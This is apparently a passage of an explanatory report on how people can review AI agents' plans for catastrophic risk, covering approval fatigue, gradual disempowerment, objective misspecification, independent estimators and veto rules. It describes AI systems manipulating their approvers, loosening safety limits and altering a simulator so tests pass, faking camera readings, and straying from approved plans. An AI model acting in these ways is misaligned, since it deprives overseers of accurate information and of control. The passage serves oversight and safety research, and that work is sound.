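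In a more direct test for Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Even so, the test is strong evidence against relying on approval of individual steps.

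Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the same agent presents. They may simply want a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan. But they seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, so a reviewer should prefer a few substantial decisions to hundreds of small ones.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are paying enough attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A reviewer would get a better measure by planting faults and counting how many the engineers catch. If they catch 2 out of 20, the reviewer shouldn't rely much on their approval.

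### Many acceptable delegations

Heitzig and Potham cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025) among those who argue that automated decisions can gradually disempower people. This is hard to see when reviewing plans because it can happen without any single plan doing much harm.

Suppose a city transfers all its decisions to AI systems through 50 plans, each covering 2 per cent of them. A reviewer who rejects only plans that transfer more than 5 per cent would approve all 50, leaving people with none of the decisions. The reviewer has to track the cumulative effect, as with small changes to a nuclear plant. If they also limited the total share transferred since a fixed starting date to 20 per cent, the eleventh plan would exceed the limit.

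Adding up percentages can still understate the loss. One plan might let agents run the pumps, which seems safe because engineers will monitor them. Another might let agents do the monitoring, which seems safe because engineers run the pumps. Each plan relies on an ability that the other removes, so a reviewer should consider each new plan together with those already approved and ask which of the six abilities would remain.

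People can also lose abilities after the last plan takes effect. After years without practice, engineers who could once take over the pumps in a day might need six months. The city would have to repeat its drills every year to notice the decline.

Delegation isn't always a loss. Automating routine work may give engineers more time to look for serious faults, and few residents want to manage details such as water pressure themselves. The reviewer should mainly ask how long it would take people to resume a task and what it would cost. A delegation that the city could reverse in a week matters much less than one that nobody could reverse without the AI system's help.

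### Influencing the overseers

The abilities in the first table don't protect people whose judgement the planner has influenced. An operator might see everything and have a working stop button, but choose not to press it because the planner has spent months persuading them that stopping is reckless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually convince inattentive approvers to accept riskier actions. The approval record wouldn't reveal this, because each approval would be genuine.

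In a plan, an attempt to mislead operators may look like good communication. "Send the operators a weekly briefing" could describe either an honest report or a campaign to win their trust. A planner can mislead people with true statements as well as false ones. Nayebi's third score checks whether each statement is true, so it would not discourage a system from telling operators that the water pressure had been normal for 30 days without mentioning that a valve was about to fail. His other scores might discourage this omission.

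Carey and Everitt's conditions also leave a gap. If people remain vigilant, the system can't use threats or deception to avoid a shutdown they need, but it could still influence their mood, preferences or decisions about other matters. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. People are better off overall, so a vigilant person has no reason to shut it down.

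Heitzig and Potham found a similar problem with maximising human power. An AI system might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them coordinate, and their measured power could rise as a result.

A reviewer can look for manipulation by comparing two groups of overseers. Suppose the planner briefs ten people and nine approve its plan, while an independent analyst briefs another ten and only four approve. The reviewer should find out which facts or arguments account for the difference, because it doesn't prove manipulation by itself. The planner may have explained the plan better, and some of the gap could be chance. If people in the first group change their minds when they hear what the analyst told the second, the planner probably left out something important.

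The reviewer should also check whether the plan gives the planner control over the overseers' information, pay or appointments. At least one person with the authority to stop the plan should get their information from sources the planner doesn't control and have no regular contact with the planner.

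## Can a plan pass every item and still cause a catastrophe?

Even overseers whom the planner has never influenced can approve a catastrophic plan if all five readings look safe. The plan might do a kind of harm that none of the variables measures, or satisfy a limit without reducing the danger it was meant to limit. The readings might be wrong, or the agents might not carry out the approved plan. Someone might also split a harmful plan into parts that each pass.

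### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI system whose objective mentions only some of the things people care about. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. But the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the system can increase one only by reducing another.

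Suppose a city values its water supply, its savings and the health of its river. Each is worth 100 × (1 − 2⁻ˣ) points at level x, so each extra unit adds half as many points as the one before. The three levels can't add up to more than 6, and the planner's objective counts only water and savings.

| Water | Savings | River | Value the planner counts | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 193.8 |
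| 2 | 2 | 2 | 150 | 225 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 175 | 175 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 187.5 | −112.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | 193.8 | −1,306.3 |

The first change helps the city. After that, the planner damages the river more and more for gains that hardly matter to anyone, while its own score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. The damage depends on how low that level is. If the river's health couldn't fall below 2, the city would end at 225, better off than it started. If it couldn't fall below 0, the city would end at 175, slightly worse off. If there is no lower limit, the loss is unbounded. Under the conditions of their main theorem, this happens whichever attributes the designers leave out.

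The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that the objective never changes and that the system eventually raises it as far as possible. It also assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. This last assumption holds if, for example, each extra unit of an attribute matters less to people, relative to the resources it takes, the more of that attribute they already have. In the model, reducing any attribute also frees resources for the others, but a real planner might have no use for some of the things its objective omits. The NeurIPS summary of the paper's reviews was favourable overall but recorded doubts about how far the results applied to real systems.

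### How much would designers have to specify?

Designers could try to include everything important. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information this would take. In their example, an AI agent maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can correct any such fault once they know about it, but there may be too many to find in advance.

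To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. One knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless but mostly harmless. The other knows its surroundings perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much worse. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. They prove that to stay above the threshold, designers need at least

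information = D ÷ p,

where D grows with the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, is p for the most attainable outcome. A small p raises the total because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to specify many alternatives.

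Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01. D is then 2.3 bits. If p is 1 in a million, designers need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get an impractically large total by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to describe and that designers would need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, so the theorem shows what makes the requirement grow but not how large it is for a real system.

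The result also depends on strong assumptions. Designers must fix the objective in advance, and it must score only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them. The agent must know its environment and optimise perfectly. What people value must be independent of what is attainable, and learning the value of one outcome must reveal nothing about the value of any other. The last assumption is the least realistic, since someone who knows that poisoning a river is bad in one city knows that it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but they argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

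### Do the theorems apply to a filter?

A reviewer asks the planner to keep each of the five variables within a limit, not to maximise them. But a planner that looks for the best plan that passes still has a fixed objective, which is to do its task as well as possible within the limits. Suppose the planner's task is to get as much water as possible, and the reviewer requires the city's savings to stay at 1 or above. The planner can still take whatever it needs from the river, so it can propose 9 for water, 1 for savings and −4 for the river. This plan passes, even though its value to the city is about −1,350.

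The information bound applies less directly, because it assumes that designers choose the objective without knowing the environment. A reviewer uses such knowledge when comparing a plan with what would otherwise happen in this city. Reviewers can also forbid particular steps whatever their outcome, and change the list between plans. Because of these differences, the theorem doesn't show that a filter must fail, though a filter may still be unsafe.

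The danger also depends on how hard the planner searches. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the plans it could write is catastrophic but passes every limit. If it submits one at random, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If it writes 10,000 plans, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one such plan is among them, and the planner will choose it if the catastrophic shortcut makes the task easier. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some objective specified with very little information can still do better than the uninformed agent if designers limit the optimisation enough. A reviewer can similarly limit the number of revisions, and should be more suspicious of a plan that passes only after many attempts.

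Another remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. At the start of the example, one more unit of water or savings is worth 25 points, while one more unit of river health is worth about 3, so an objective that ignores the river is a good guide. Once all three levels reach 2, the attributes matter equally, and people should stop the system or give it a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. If it could destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch the system off immediately. People must also remain able to change the objective, so a reviewer who approves a plan in stages has to protect human oversight at every stage.

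### Can general variables catch harms nobody listed?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if a system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, an improvement in a suitably chosen objective is a real improvement. Nobody can keep everything constant, but impact measures try to limit changes without naming each attribute. For example, relative reachability would register the permanent death of a river even if nobody had thought to list rivers. A ledger of access would record a password without anyone predicting how an agent might misuse it. This is a good reason to include general variables, since a list of specific disasters would miss any that its writers had not imagined.

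However, a variable can reflect only what the model of the world describes. If the model includes the river's flow but not its fish, a plan that kills the fish will leave every state in the model as reachable as before.

General variables can also miss harms that are severe but reversible. Suppose a plan leaves a million people in constant pain for ten years. A cheap drug could end the pain at any time, but the plan doesn't provide it. Nobody dies, nobody gains access to anything or loses oversight, and people can still choose any future that was open to them before. All five readings would look good. A reviewer could add a variable for severe suffering, but there may be other gaps. It would help to ask the people affected what they fear from the plan before showing them the readings, because good results may discourage them from raising other concerns.

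### Limits that make the worst case worse

A planner can also respond to a limit in a way that increases the danger. Financial firms often use a percentile limit called value-at-risk, which caps the chance of losing more than a certain amount at, for example, 1 per cent. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro modelled investors under such a limit and found that these investors often take more risk than investors without one, and therefore lose more when losses occur.

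Suppose a trader faces 100 equally likely outcomes and would lose £2 million in five of them. A new rule allows at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than £1 million. The trader cuts the loss to £1 million in four of the five bad outcomes and in exchange accepts a loss of £6 million in the fifth. The trader now obeys the rule, but the largest possible loss has tripled.

A planner could do the same with deaths. Suppose a city has five small dams, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing and killing 60 people. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 50 deaths is about 4.9 per cent. A planner who must keep that chance to 1 per cent or less could replace the dams with one large dam that has a 1 per cent chance of failing and killing 300 people. The plan would pass, although the expected number of deaths would still be three and a dam failure would kill five times as many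 people.

Basak and Shapiro suggest limiting the expected loss instead. In the trading example, the expected loss is £100,000 before and after the change, so rearranging the losses would no longer help the trader meet the limit. The change would even count as worse under expected shortfall, because the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes rises from £2 million to £6 million.

Other financial models suggest that percentile limits sometimes backfire, but not always. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that investors with these limits tend to make markets less volatile, as regulators intended, but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, where prices can jump suddenly, the investor buys more protection and the problem Basak and Shapiro found becomes less serious. To check a plan made under a percentile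 limit, a reviewer can ask for the plan that the planner would have proposed without it and compare the two. If the limit lowered the percentile figure but made the worst outcomes worse, the reviewer should reject the change.

### Figures that are wrong

All of this assumes that the readings are accurate. Christiano and colleagues illustrate one way they could be wrong with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has many sensors and moving parts that its owner doesn't know how to operate. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system chooses a series whose forecast looks good to people.

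The owner can follow what a simple series of actions will do, but a more complicated one might put a fake diamond on the pedestal or make the camera show an old picture. Both would look as good as a safe diamond, so the system might choose either. Extra cameras would make this harder, but a capable enough system might defeat them all. Christiano and colleagues would also prefer not to rely on adding sensors faster than an AI system can find ways around them.

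The proposed alternative is to train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions using the information in the prediction model. That model must represent the tampering somehow, since it correctly predicted the effect on the camera. But people can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the true answer is indistinguishable from one that gives the answer people would believe, because the two differ only when people are fooled. If people make mistakes in the training examples, the reporter that matches their beliefs will fit the examples better.

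Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals for solving this problem. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 but also gave counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change when the world changes, even if the camera picture stays the same. A dishonest reporter could pass by choosing at random among the stories that fit the picture. Another idea was to penalise abrupt changes in the answers when the model's internal state has hardly changed. But a model might store facts as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

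The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample shows that a method could fail, not that it usually will. That standard is sensible for a reviewer who wants to prevent extinction, but several independent sensors may be good enough for a routine plan.

### Who should estimate the variables?

Readings can mislead even without tampering. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, each of which would kill 40 people. It estimates the deaths honestly, but its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 8. If the planner submits that plan, the reviewer will see a reading of 8 for a plan that would kill 40. The table compares this with the results from other estimators.

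| Method | Typical reading for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| The planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimate | 8 |
| A second system then estimates that plan, and its errors are independent of the planner's | 40 |
| A second system then estimates that plan, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the planner's | 14 |
| Three independent models estimate every plan, and the planner chooses the plan whose highest estimate is lowest | 26 |

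The planner should therefore not supply the figures that decide whether its plan passes. But a second system helps much less if it makes the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same data. The two systems also need separate evidence, because if both read the same faulty gauge, they will agree on the wrong water level. A reviewer can test for shared errors by asking both systems to estimate the results of past projects, using projects where the reviewer knows the results and the systems don't. The planner shouldn't see the second system's estimates, or it can keep revising its plan until that system also makes a mistake in the plan's favour.

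The last row is a version of the pessimistic approach that davidad favours, in which a plan must pass under every model in a set. This makes errors harder to exploit, because all three models have to underestimate the harm at once, but the reading is still 14 too low. The guarantee holds only if at least one model predicts at least as much harm as the plan would cause. Adding models makes this more likely but also blocks more good plans. A single absurd model that predicted disaster from every dam repair would block every repair, so someone still has to decide which models are credible.

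Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that would learn to explain the world and estimate probabilities without acting in it. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded what people were willing to accept.

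*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. The training data would distinguish facts from claims, so that the system would not treat "the plant manager said the water is safe" as the same kind of evidence as a measurement. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects after people acted on it, because that might teach the system to give answers that change the world. The system would learn only to fit data that it can't influence.

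They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because a large harm would require it to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Their bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If we group possible predictors by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million. If C were instead a billion, the bound would be 1 and offer no protection. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but the bound doesn't give their values. They also describe what the system for separating facts from claims must do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

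This is the most promising of the three remedies against a predictor that has aims of its own, but its guarantee leaves out several problems that matter in plan review. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the mistakes a planner would find by searching through 1,000 plans. An ideal predictor would allow for its own uncertainty and be much harder to exploit this way, but a real one will fall short. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the data contain enough information to recognise the danger. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem of the guarded diamond is only partly solved, since the predictor might represent some things internally that it can't put into words.

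The 2026 version of the guardrail measures how much an action raises the log-odds of harm, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent therefore counts about the same as raising it from 30 to 46 per cent, because both roughly double the odds. A reviewer who used this rule should also look at the ordinary probabilities.

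### Agents that don't follow the plan

Even perfect estimates describe only the plan as written. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents follow the plans they state. Three language models each wrote a plan, then carried it out using a standard program that chooses one action at a time in response to the latest result. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent completed the plan's steps in the declared order, even if it did other things in between.

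| Tasks | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|
| Simulated household jobs | 22–27% |
| Using recorded websites | 28–45% |
| Fixing software | 12–25% |
| Using simulated websites | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, agents across the three models followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. A plan with 4,000 steps is far outside the range of these tests, but the trend suggests that agents may follow such plans even less often.

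These results show drift rather than deception. An agent might skip a step because it was no longer needed, and stronger models may keep to their plans better. The measurements are also uncertain, since the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human judges on a sample of 100 household runs, although the judges agreed with each other about as little. But because the check allowed extra actions, an agent could pass it and still do things that no reviewer had approved.

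Reading the plan carefully wouldn't solve this. On the household tasks, an AI judge's marks for plan quality had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded. A program that enforced the plan did help. With one model, the success rate rose from 48 to 84 per cent when the program divided the job into smaller goals and assigned them in order. Even then, the agents completed only about four-fifths of the planned steps before they ran out of time. If a real plan ended with safety inspections, the agents might never reach them.

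A reviewer should therefore approve a plan together with a control program that blocks any action not in the plan and doesn't start a step until the required checks are complete. If the agents need to do something else, the plan should go back to the reviewer with new estimates. This assumes that the agents can't get around the control program, so someone has to test that separately.

### Plans that pass in parts

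A planner could also divide a dangerous plan into several harmless-looking ones. If the limit is 5 expected deaths per plan, 20 plans with 4 expected deaths each would all pass, for a total of 80 expected deaths. The reviewer can prevent this by keeping a running total, as nuclear regulators expect for small changes to a reactor. Each approved plan uses up part of a shared allowance, and the reviewer stops approving plans once the allowance is gone.

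Some plans are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a city receives three proposals for the same week. The first switches off the chlorine alarms for replacement, the second gives a contractor's agent control of the chlorine pumps, and the third postpones the daily water tests. Each has 0.01 expected deaths by itself because the other safeguards would catch a mistake. If all three went ahead, nobody would notice an overdose for a week, and expected deaths would rise to 30, though a reviewer who added up the separate figures would get 0.03.

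To catch this, the reviewer should forecast the world with every approved plan in place, then add the new one and compare:

effect of the new plan = harm(approved plans + new plan) − harm(approved plans).

If the city has already approved the first two plans, which together have 0.02 expected deaths, the effect of approving the third is 29.98 more. Rejecting it would prevent the harm, although moving the alarm replacement to April would often be easier. The running total should add up these effects instead of the separate estimates.

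The calculation works only if the reviewer knows about the other plans. A planner could send one to the city, another to the contractor and a third to the laboratory that tests the water. The three reviewers would need shared records, which companies may resist because plans contain trade secrets. To reveal less, the records could list only which systems a plan affects, when, and who gains access. They shouldn't rely on the submitter's name, since a planner can hold power through a second agent.

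If the limits reset every January, a planner can use up the full allowance each year. That may be acceptable for temporary risks, but permanent losses should never drop out of the total, and access should count until someone revokes it. A reviewer may also never see the last step of a harmful scheme, because an agent that already controls the pumps can misuse them without another approved plan. The reviewer therefore has to consider what the approved plans make possible as well as the actions they describe.

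Better predictors won't remove the need to assess proposals together. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues relies on the difficulty of making many coordinated errors. If ten steps were each visibly dangerous, and a predictor had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each one, it would miss all ten only once in 10 billion times. In the chlorine example, however, the estimate of 0.01 is correct for each proposal, so even an accurate predictor would let all three through unless someone asked about their combined effect.

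## What would the checklist look like, applied to one plan?

The checklist below fits the five variables on one page. Entries marked † adapt published proposals. The other entries, including every veto threshold, are new and untested.

| Variable | Question | Measure | Baseline | Evidence required | Veto threshold | If the answer is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | How many people could the plan kill? | Expected deaths, and the chance of more than 50† | The current operators carry on† | Two forecasts made independently of the planner | The chance of more than 50 deaths rises by over 1 in 10,000 | Use the most pessimistic credible forecast† |
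| Irreversibility | What could people not undo? | Worst class of any step, from R0 to R4†, and time to recover | The world if the plan stopped just before each step† | A rehearsed recovery on a copy of the system | An essential system would take over 30 days to restore | Treat the step as R4† |
| Resources and access | Who would gain more than the task needs? | Excess money, credentials and computing power for each party | What each party could do without the plan† | An estimate of the task's needs from someone other than the planner | Excess access to an essential system, or access that never expires | Assume the access is full and permanent |
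| Human oversight | Could people stop a mistake in time? | Time until harm, minus time to detect, decide and intervene† | The same calculation for today's system | A timed drill with planted faults | People would need longer than they have | Assume nobody can intervene |
| Lost options | Could people still change course once they know more? | Decisions still open when the first results arrive, and the value of a trial† | Full approval today | A description of what people would learn and what they might then do differently | None, but return the plan if a trial is worth more than full approval | Start with a trial, unless delay is dangerous |

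The 50-death threshold comes from California's law. Ammann suggested using inaction as a baseline, and davidad preferred to rely on the worst of several credible models. The baselines for irreversibility and access are adapted from work by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues. The sequence in the oversight row comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and the value of a trial is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

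The irreversibility row uses Waghmare and Sufi's classes, which run from R0 (no outside effect) to R4 (permanent). Under their rules, a step takes the class of its worst effect. Anyone who lowers a step's class must record a reason, and no one can lower it if the step discloses information.

The threshold in the table depends on how long an essential system would take to restore. An R4 step that doesn't affect an essential system needs only specific approval. Vetoing every R4 step would be simpler, but it would block too much, since even a text message warning customers about the heat is R4.

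The last column makes the planner responsible for missing evidence. If an unknown answer counted as a pass, a planner could get a dangerous plan approved by leaving out unfavorable measurements.

### Two plans for a heatwave

Suppose an electricity operator expects substations to overload and fail during a coming heatwave, leaving people without air conditioning. An AI system proposes two plans for installing new control software that would spread the load better.

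Plan A replaces the software at all 400 substations in one weekend. It gives the AI agents permanent administrator credentials and removes the manual overrides, the switches that let engineers run a substation by hand. The plan would save 40 lives but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a blackout that kills 2,000 people.

Plan B starts with the ten most overloaded substations. The agents' credentials expire after 14 days, and the engineers keep their overrides. This plan would save 25 lives and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the same blackout.

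| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved from the heat | 40 | 25 |
| Expected deaths from a blackout | 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 | 2,000 × 0.00001 = 0.02 |
| Net lives saved | 38 | 24.98 |
| Net lives saved if a blackout is ten times as likely | 40 − 20 = 20 | 25 − 0.2 = 24.8 |

Plan A saves about 13 more lives on average, so a reviewer who looked only at the net effect on expected deaths would choose it. But if both blackout probabilities are ten times too low, plan B saves more. The plans tie when both true probabilities are about 7.6 times the planner's figures. Nobody can estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance to within a factor of 7.6 for software that has never run at 400 substations at once.

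Plan B saves more lives on average if there is more than about a 7 per cent chance that both of the planner's figures are a hundred times too low. The reviewer can therefore prefer plan B without believing that the figures are wrong.

The net figure also doesn't show who dies. The people plan A kills in a blackout may have been in no danger from the heat. The first row of the checklist therefore counts only the people a plan would kill.

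The other readings depend on a few more invented details. Suppose refitting the overrides would take 18 months and faulty software would take 3 hours to bring down the grid. Engineers with overrides would need 2 hours to notice the fault, decide what to do and take control. Without overrides, they would need 7.5 hours in total because they would have to disconnect equipment at each site.

| Reading | Plan A | Plan B |
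|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 50 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Time to restore the earlier system | 18 months | 1 day |
| Excess access in the first year | 145,200 system-days | None |
| Time to spare when people intervene | −4.5 hours | +1 hour |
| Substations still undecided when the first results arrive | 0 | 390 |

The access figure for plan A is 400 systems times 365 days, minus the 800 system-days needed for a weekend's work. Plan A crosses the first four veto thresholds and plan B crosses none. The threshold for deaths is invented, but any value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would give the same result.

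The last row also favours plan B, but it wouldn't justify a trial by itself. By the planner's figures, even a trial that revealed every fault could prevent only the 2 expected deaths from plan A's blackout, while starting small saves 15 fewer people from this heatwave. If the blackout were ten times as likely, such a trial could prevent 20 expected deaths and would be worth the delay.

A trial at ten substations could miss a fault in the software. If the fault appeared at 1 substation in 20, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten showed it. Ten good results would therefore be a reason to try another 40 substations, but a poor reason to change the other 390 in one weekend.

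### Adding up the scores

In this example four variables favour one plan and one favours the other, so the reviewer needs a rule for combining them. The most familiar rule is a weighted sum, in which the reviewer scores each variable, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

There is good evidence that sums with simple weights work well for ordinary predictions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with formulas that gave every variable the same weight. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the last column, researchers fitted the weights to some of the cases and tested them on others.

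| What people tried to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient had a neurosis or a psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every case and beat the fitted weights in three of the four. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing which facts to look at but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and recorded several features of each. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

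This suits a plan reviewer, who usually knows which direction is worse for each variable but has no data for choosing weights. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal ones. With five variables, that means 75 to 100 plans with known results, and predicting catastrophes would require that enough of those plans ended in one.

Equal weights make sense only if the scores are on a common scale, because otherwise changing the units would change the answer. Dawes put the variables on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each case was from the average. This doesn't work with only two plans, because each variable would give +1 to the better plan and −1 to the worse one, however large the difference. Plan B would win on four variables to one, even if plan A saved a million lives.

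The operator could instead compare both plans with its last 50 plans. Suppose these are the two plans' scores, in standard deviations better than an average plan.

| Variable | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Net lives saved | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Irreversibility | −2 | +0.5 |
| Resources and access | −3 | +0.5 |
| Human oversight | −2 | 0 |
| Lost options | −1 | +1 |
| Sum with equal weights | −6.5 | +2.5 |

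Plan A would win only if lives counted for more than ten times as much as each of the other variables. Some people would say they should. A weighted sum at least makes this disagreement visible, unlike a reviewer's general impression.

But removing the overrides affects three rows, so the sum partly counts one decision three times. A sum also lets a planner offset any harm with a large enough benefit. If plan A claimed to save enough lives, it would outscore plan B even though it still removed the overrides.

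Dawes's evidence also comes from a much easier problem, predicting common outcomes such as grades. A formula that ranks students well on average could be useless for finding the one plan in 10,000 that would be a disaster.

His account of a dispute in Denver may be more useful to a plan reviewer than the correlations. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new type of bullet, which opponents said would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, so politicians were making claims about ballistics and ballistics experts were making policy. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, then asked the experts to rate each bullet on those points alone. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious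 injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

An electricity operator could divide the work in the same way. Residents and regulators would decide how much a lost override matters, and engineers would estimate how long it takes to refit one. Dawes adds that only eight of the bullets were worth considering, because each of the others had an alternative that was at least as good in both respects and better in one. Before anyone argues about weights, a reviewer can likewise discard any plan that another plan beats in this way.

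### Strict rankings and vetoes

A strict ranking avoids weights. The reviewer compares plans on the most important variable and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Nayebi's proposal for an AI system's own goals uses this kind of ranking, with approval first and the task last.

If net lives come first, the reviewer chooses plan A and never looks at the overrides, because two forecasts almost never tie exactly. Plan A would win even if it saved only 0.01 more lives. If oversight comes first, plan B wins, but so would a plan that gave engineers one more minute to react and saved nobody.

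The reviewer could treat small differences as ties, but this can make the rankings circular. Suppose differences of fewer than 10 lives don't count. Plan P saves 40 lives and has the worst oversight, plan Q saves 32 with better oversight, and plan R saves 24 with the best. Q beats P and R beats Q on oversight, but P beats R because it saves 16 more lives. The choice then depends on which two plans the reviewer compares first.

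If each threshold is a separate veto, the reviewer rejects any plan that crosses one and chooses among the rest by net lives saved. Plan A therefore fails and plan B passes. Saving more lives can't make up for removing the overrides, and the reviewer doesn't have to decide how many lives a credential is worth.

A veto should normally send a plan back to the planner with the reason. Suppose the planner returns with plan C, which still changes all 400 substations but keeps the overrides and uses credentials that expire after the weekend. If the overrides would let engineers stop 19 of every 20 blackouts, the chance of a blackout falls to 1 in 20,000 and net lives saved rise to 39.9. Plan C is better than plan A on every reading except the number of decisions left open, where they are equal. Plan A's permanent credentials and missing overrides made it more dangerous and saved no additional lives.

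Plan C passes on the planner's figures, but the checklist uses the most pessimistic credible forecast when the answer is uncertain. If that forecast makes a blackout ten times as likely, the chance is 1 in 2,000 and plan C fails, although it would still save 39 lives on average. The reviewer would then approve plan B, which would save about 14 fewer lives on average. People should know that figure when they decide whether the veto is worth the loss. If they think it isn't, they can change the threshold for future plans or pay for better evidence about the blackout.

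Vetoes may do more harm as planners improve, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes has less to gain from being stopped. On airline tasks, Kang and colleagues' gate helped the four weaker models but lowered the scores of the two strongest, from 0.53 to 0.45 and from 0.66 to 0.54. They also designed a version that asks the user to confirm a doubtful action, which may be a better response near a threshold, but they haven't compared its results with those of other methods.

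Blocking unsafe steps one by one can also fail to make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in AI agents. In one, a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain. Still, it is a reason to apply the thresholds to the whole plan and to check a revised plan from the beginning.

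Separate vetoes are the best of these rules for avoiding a catastrophe. A sum with equal weights is more useful for ordinary decisions, such as which of 200 plans to examine first. A strict ranking is the least useful rule when the variables are uncertain estimates.

### Why coloured grids mislead

Many organisations would put these plans on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found serious mathematical faults in this method.

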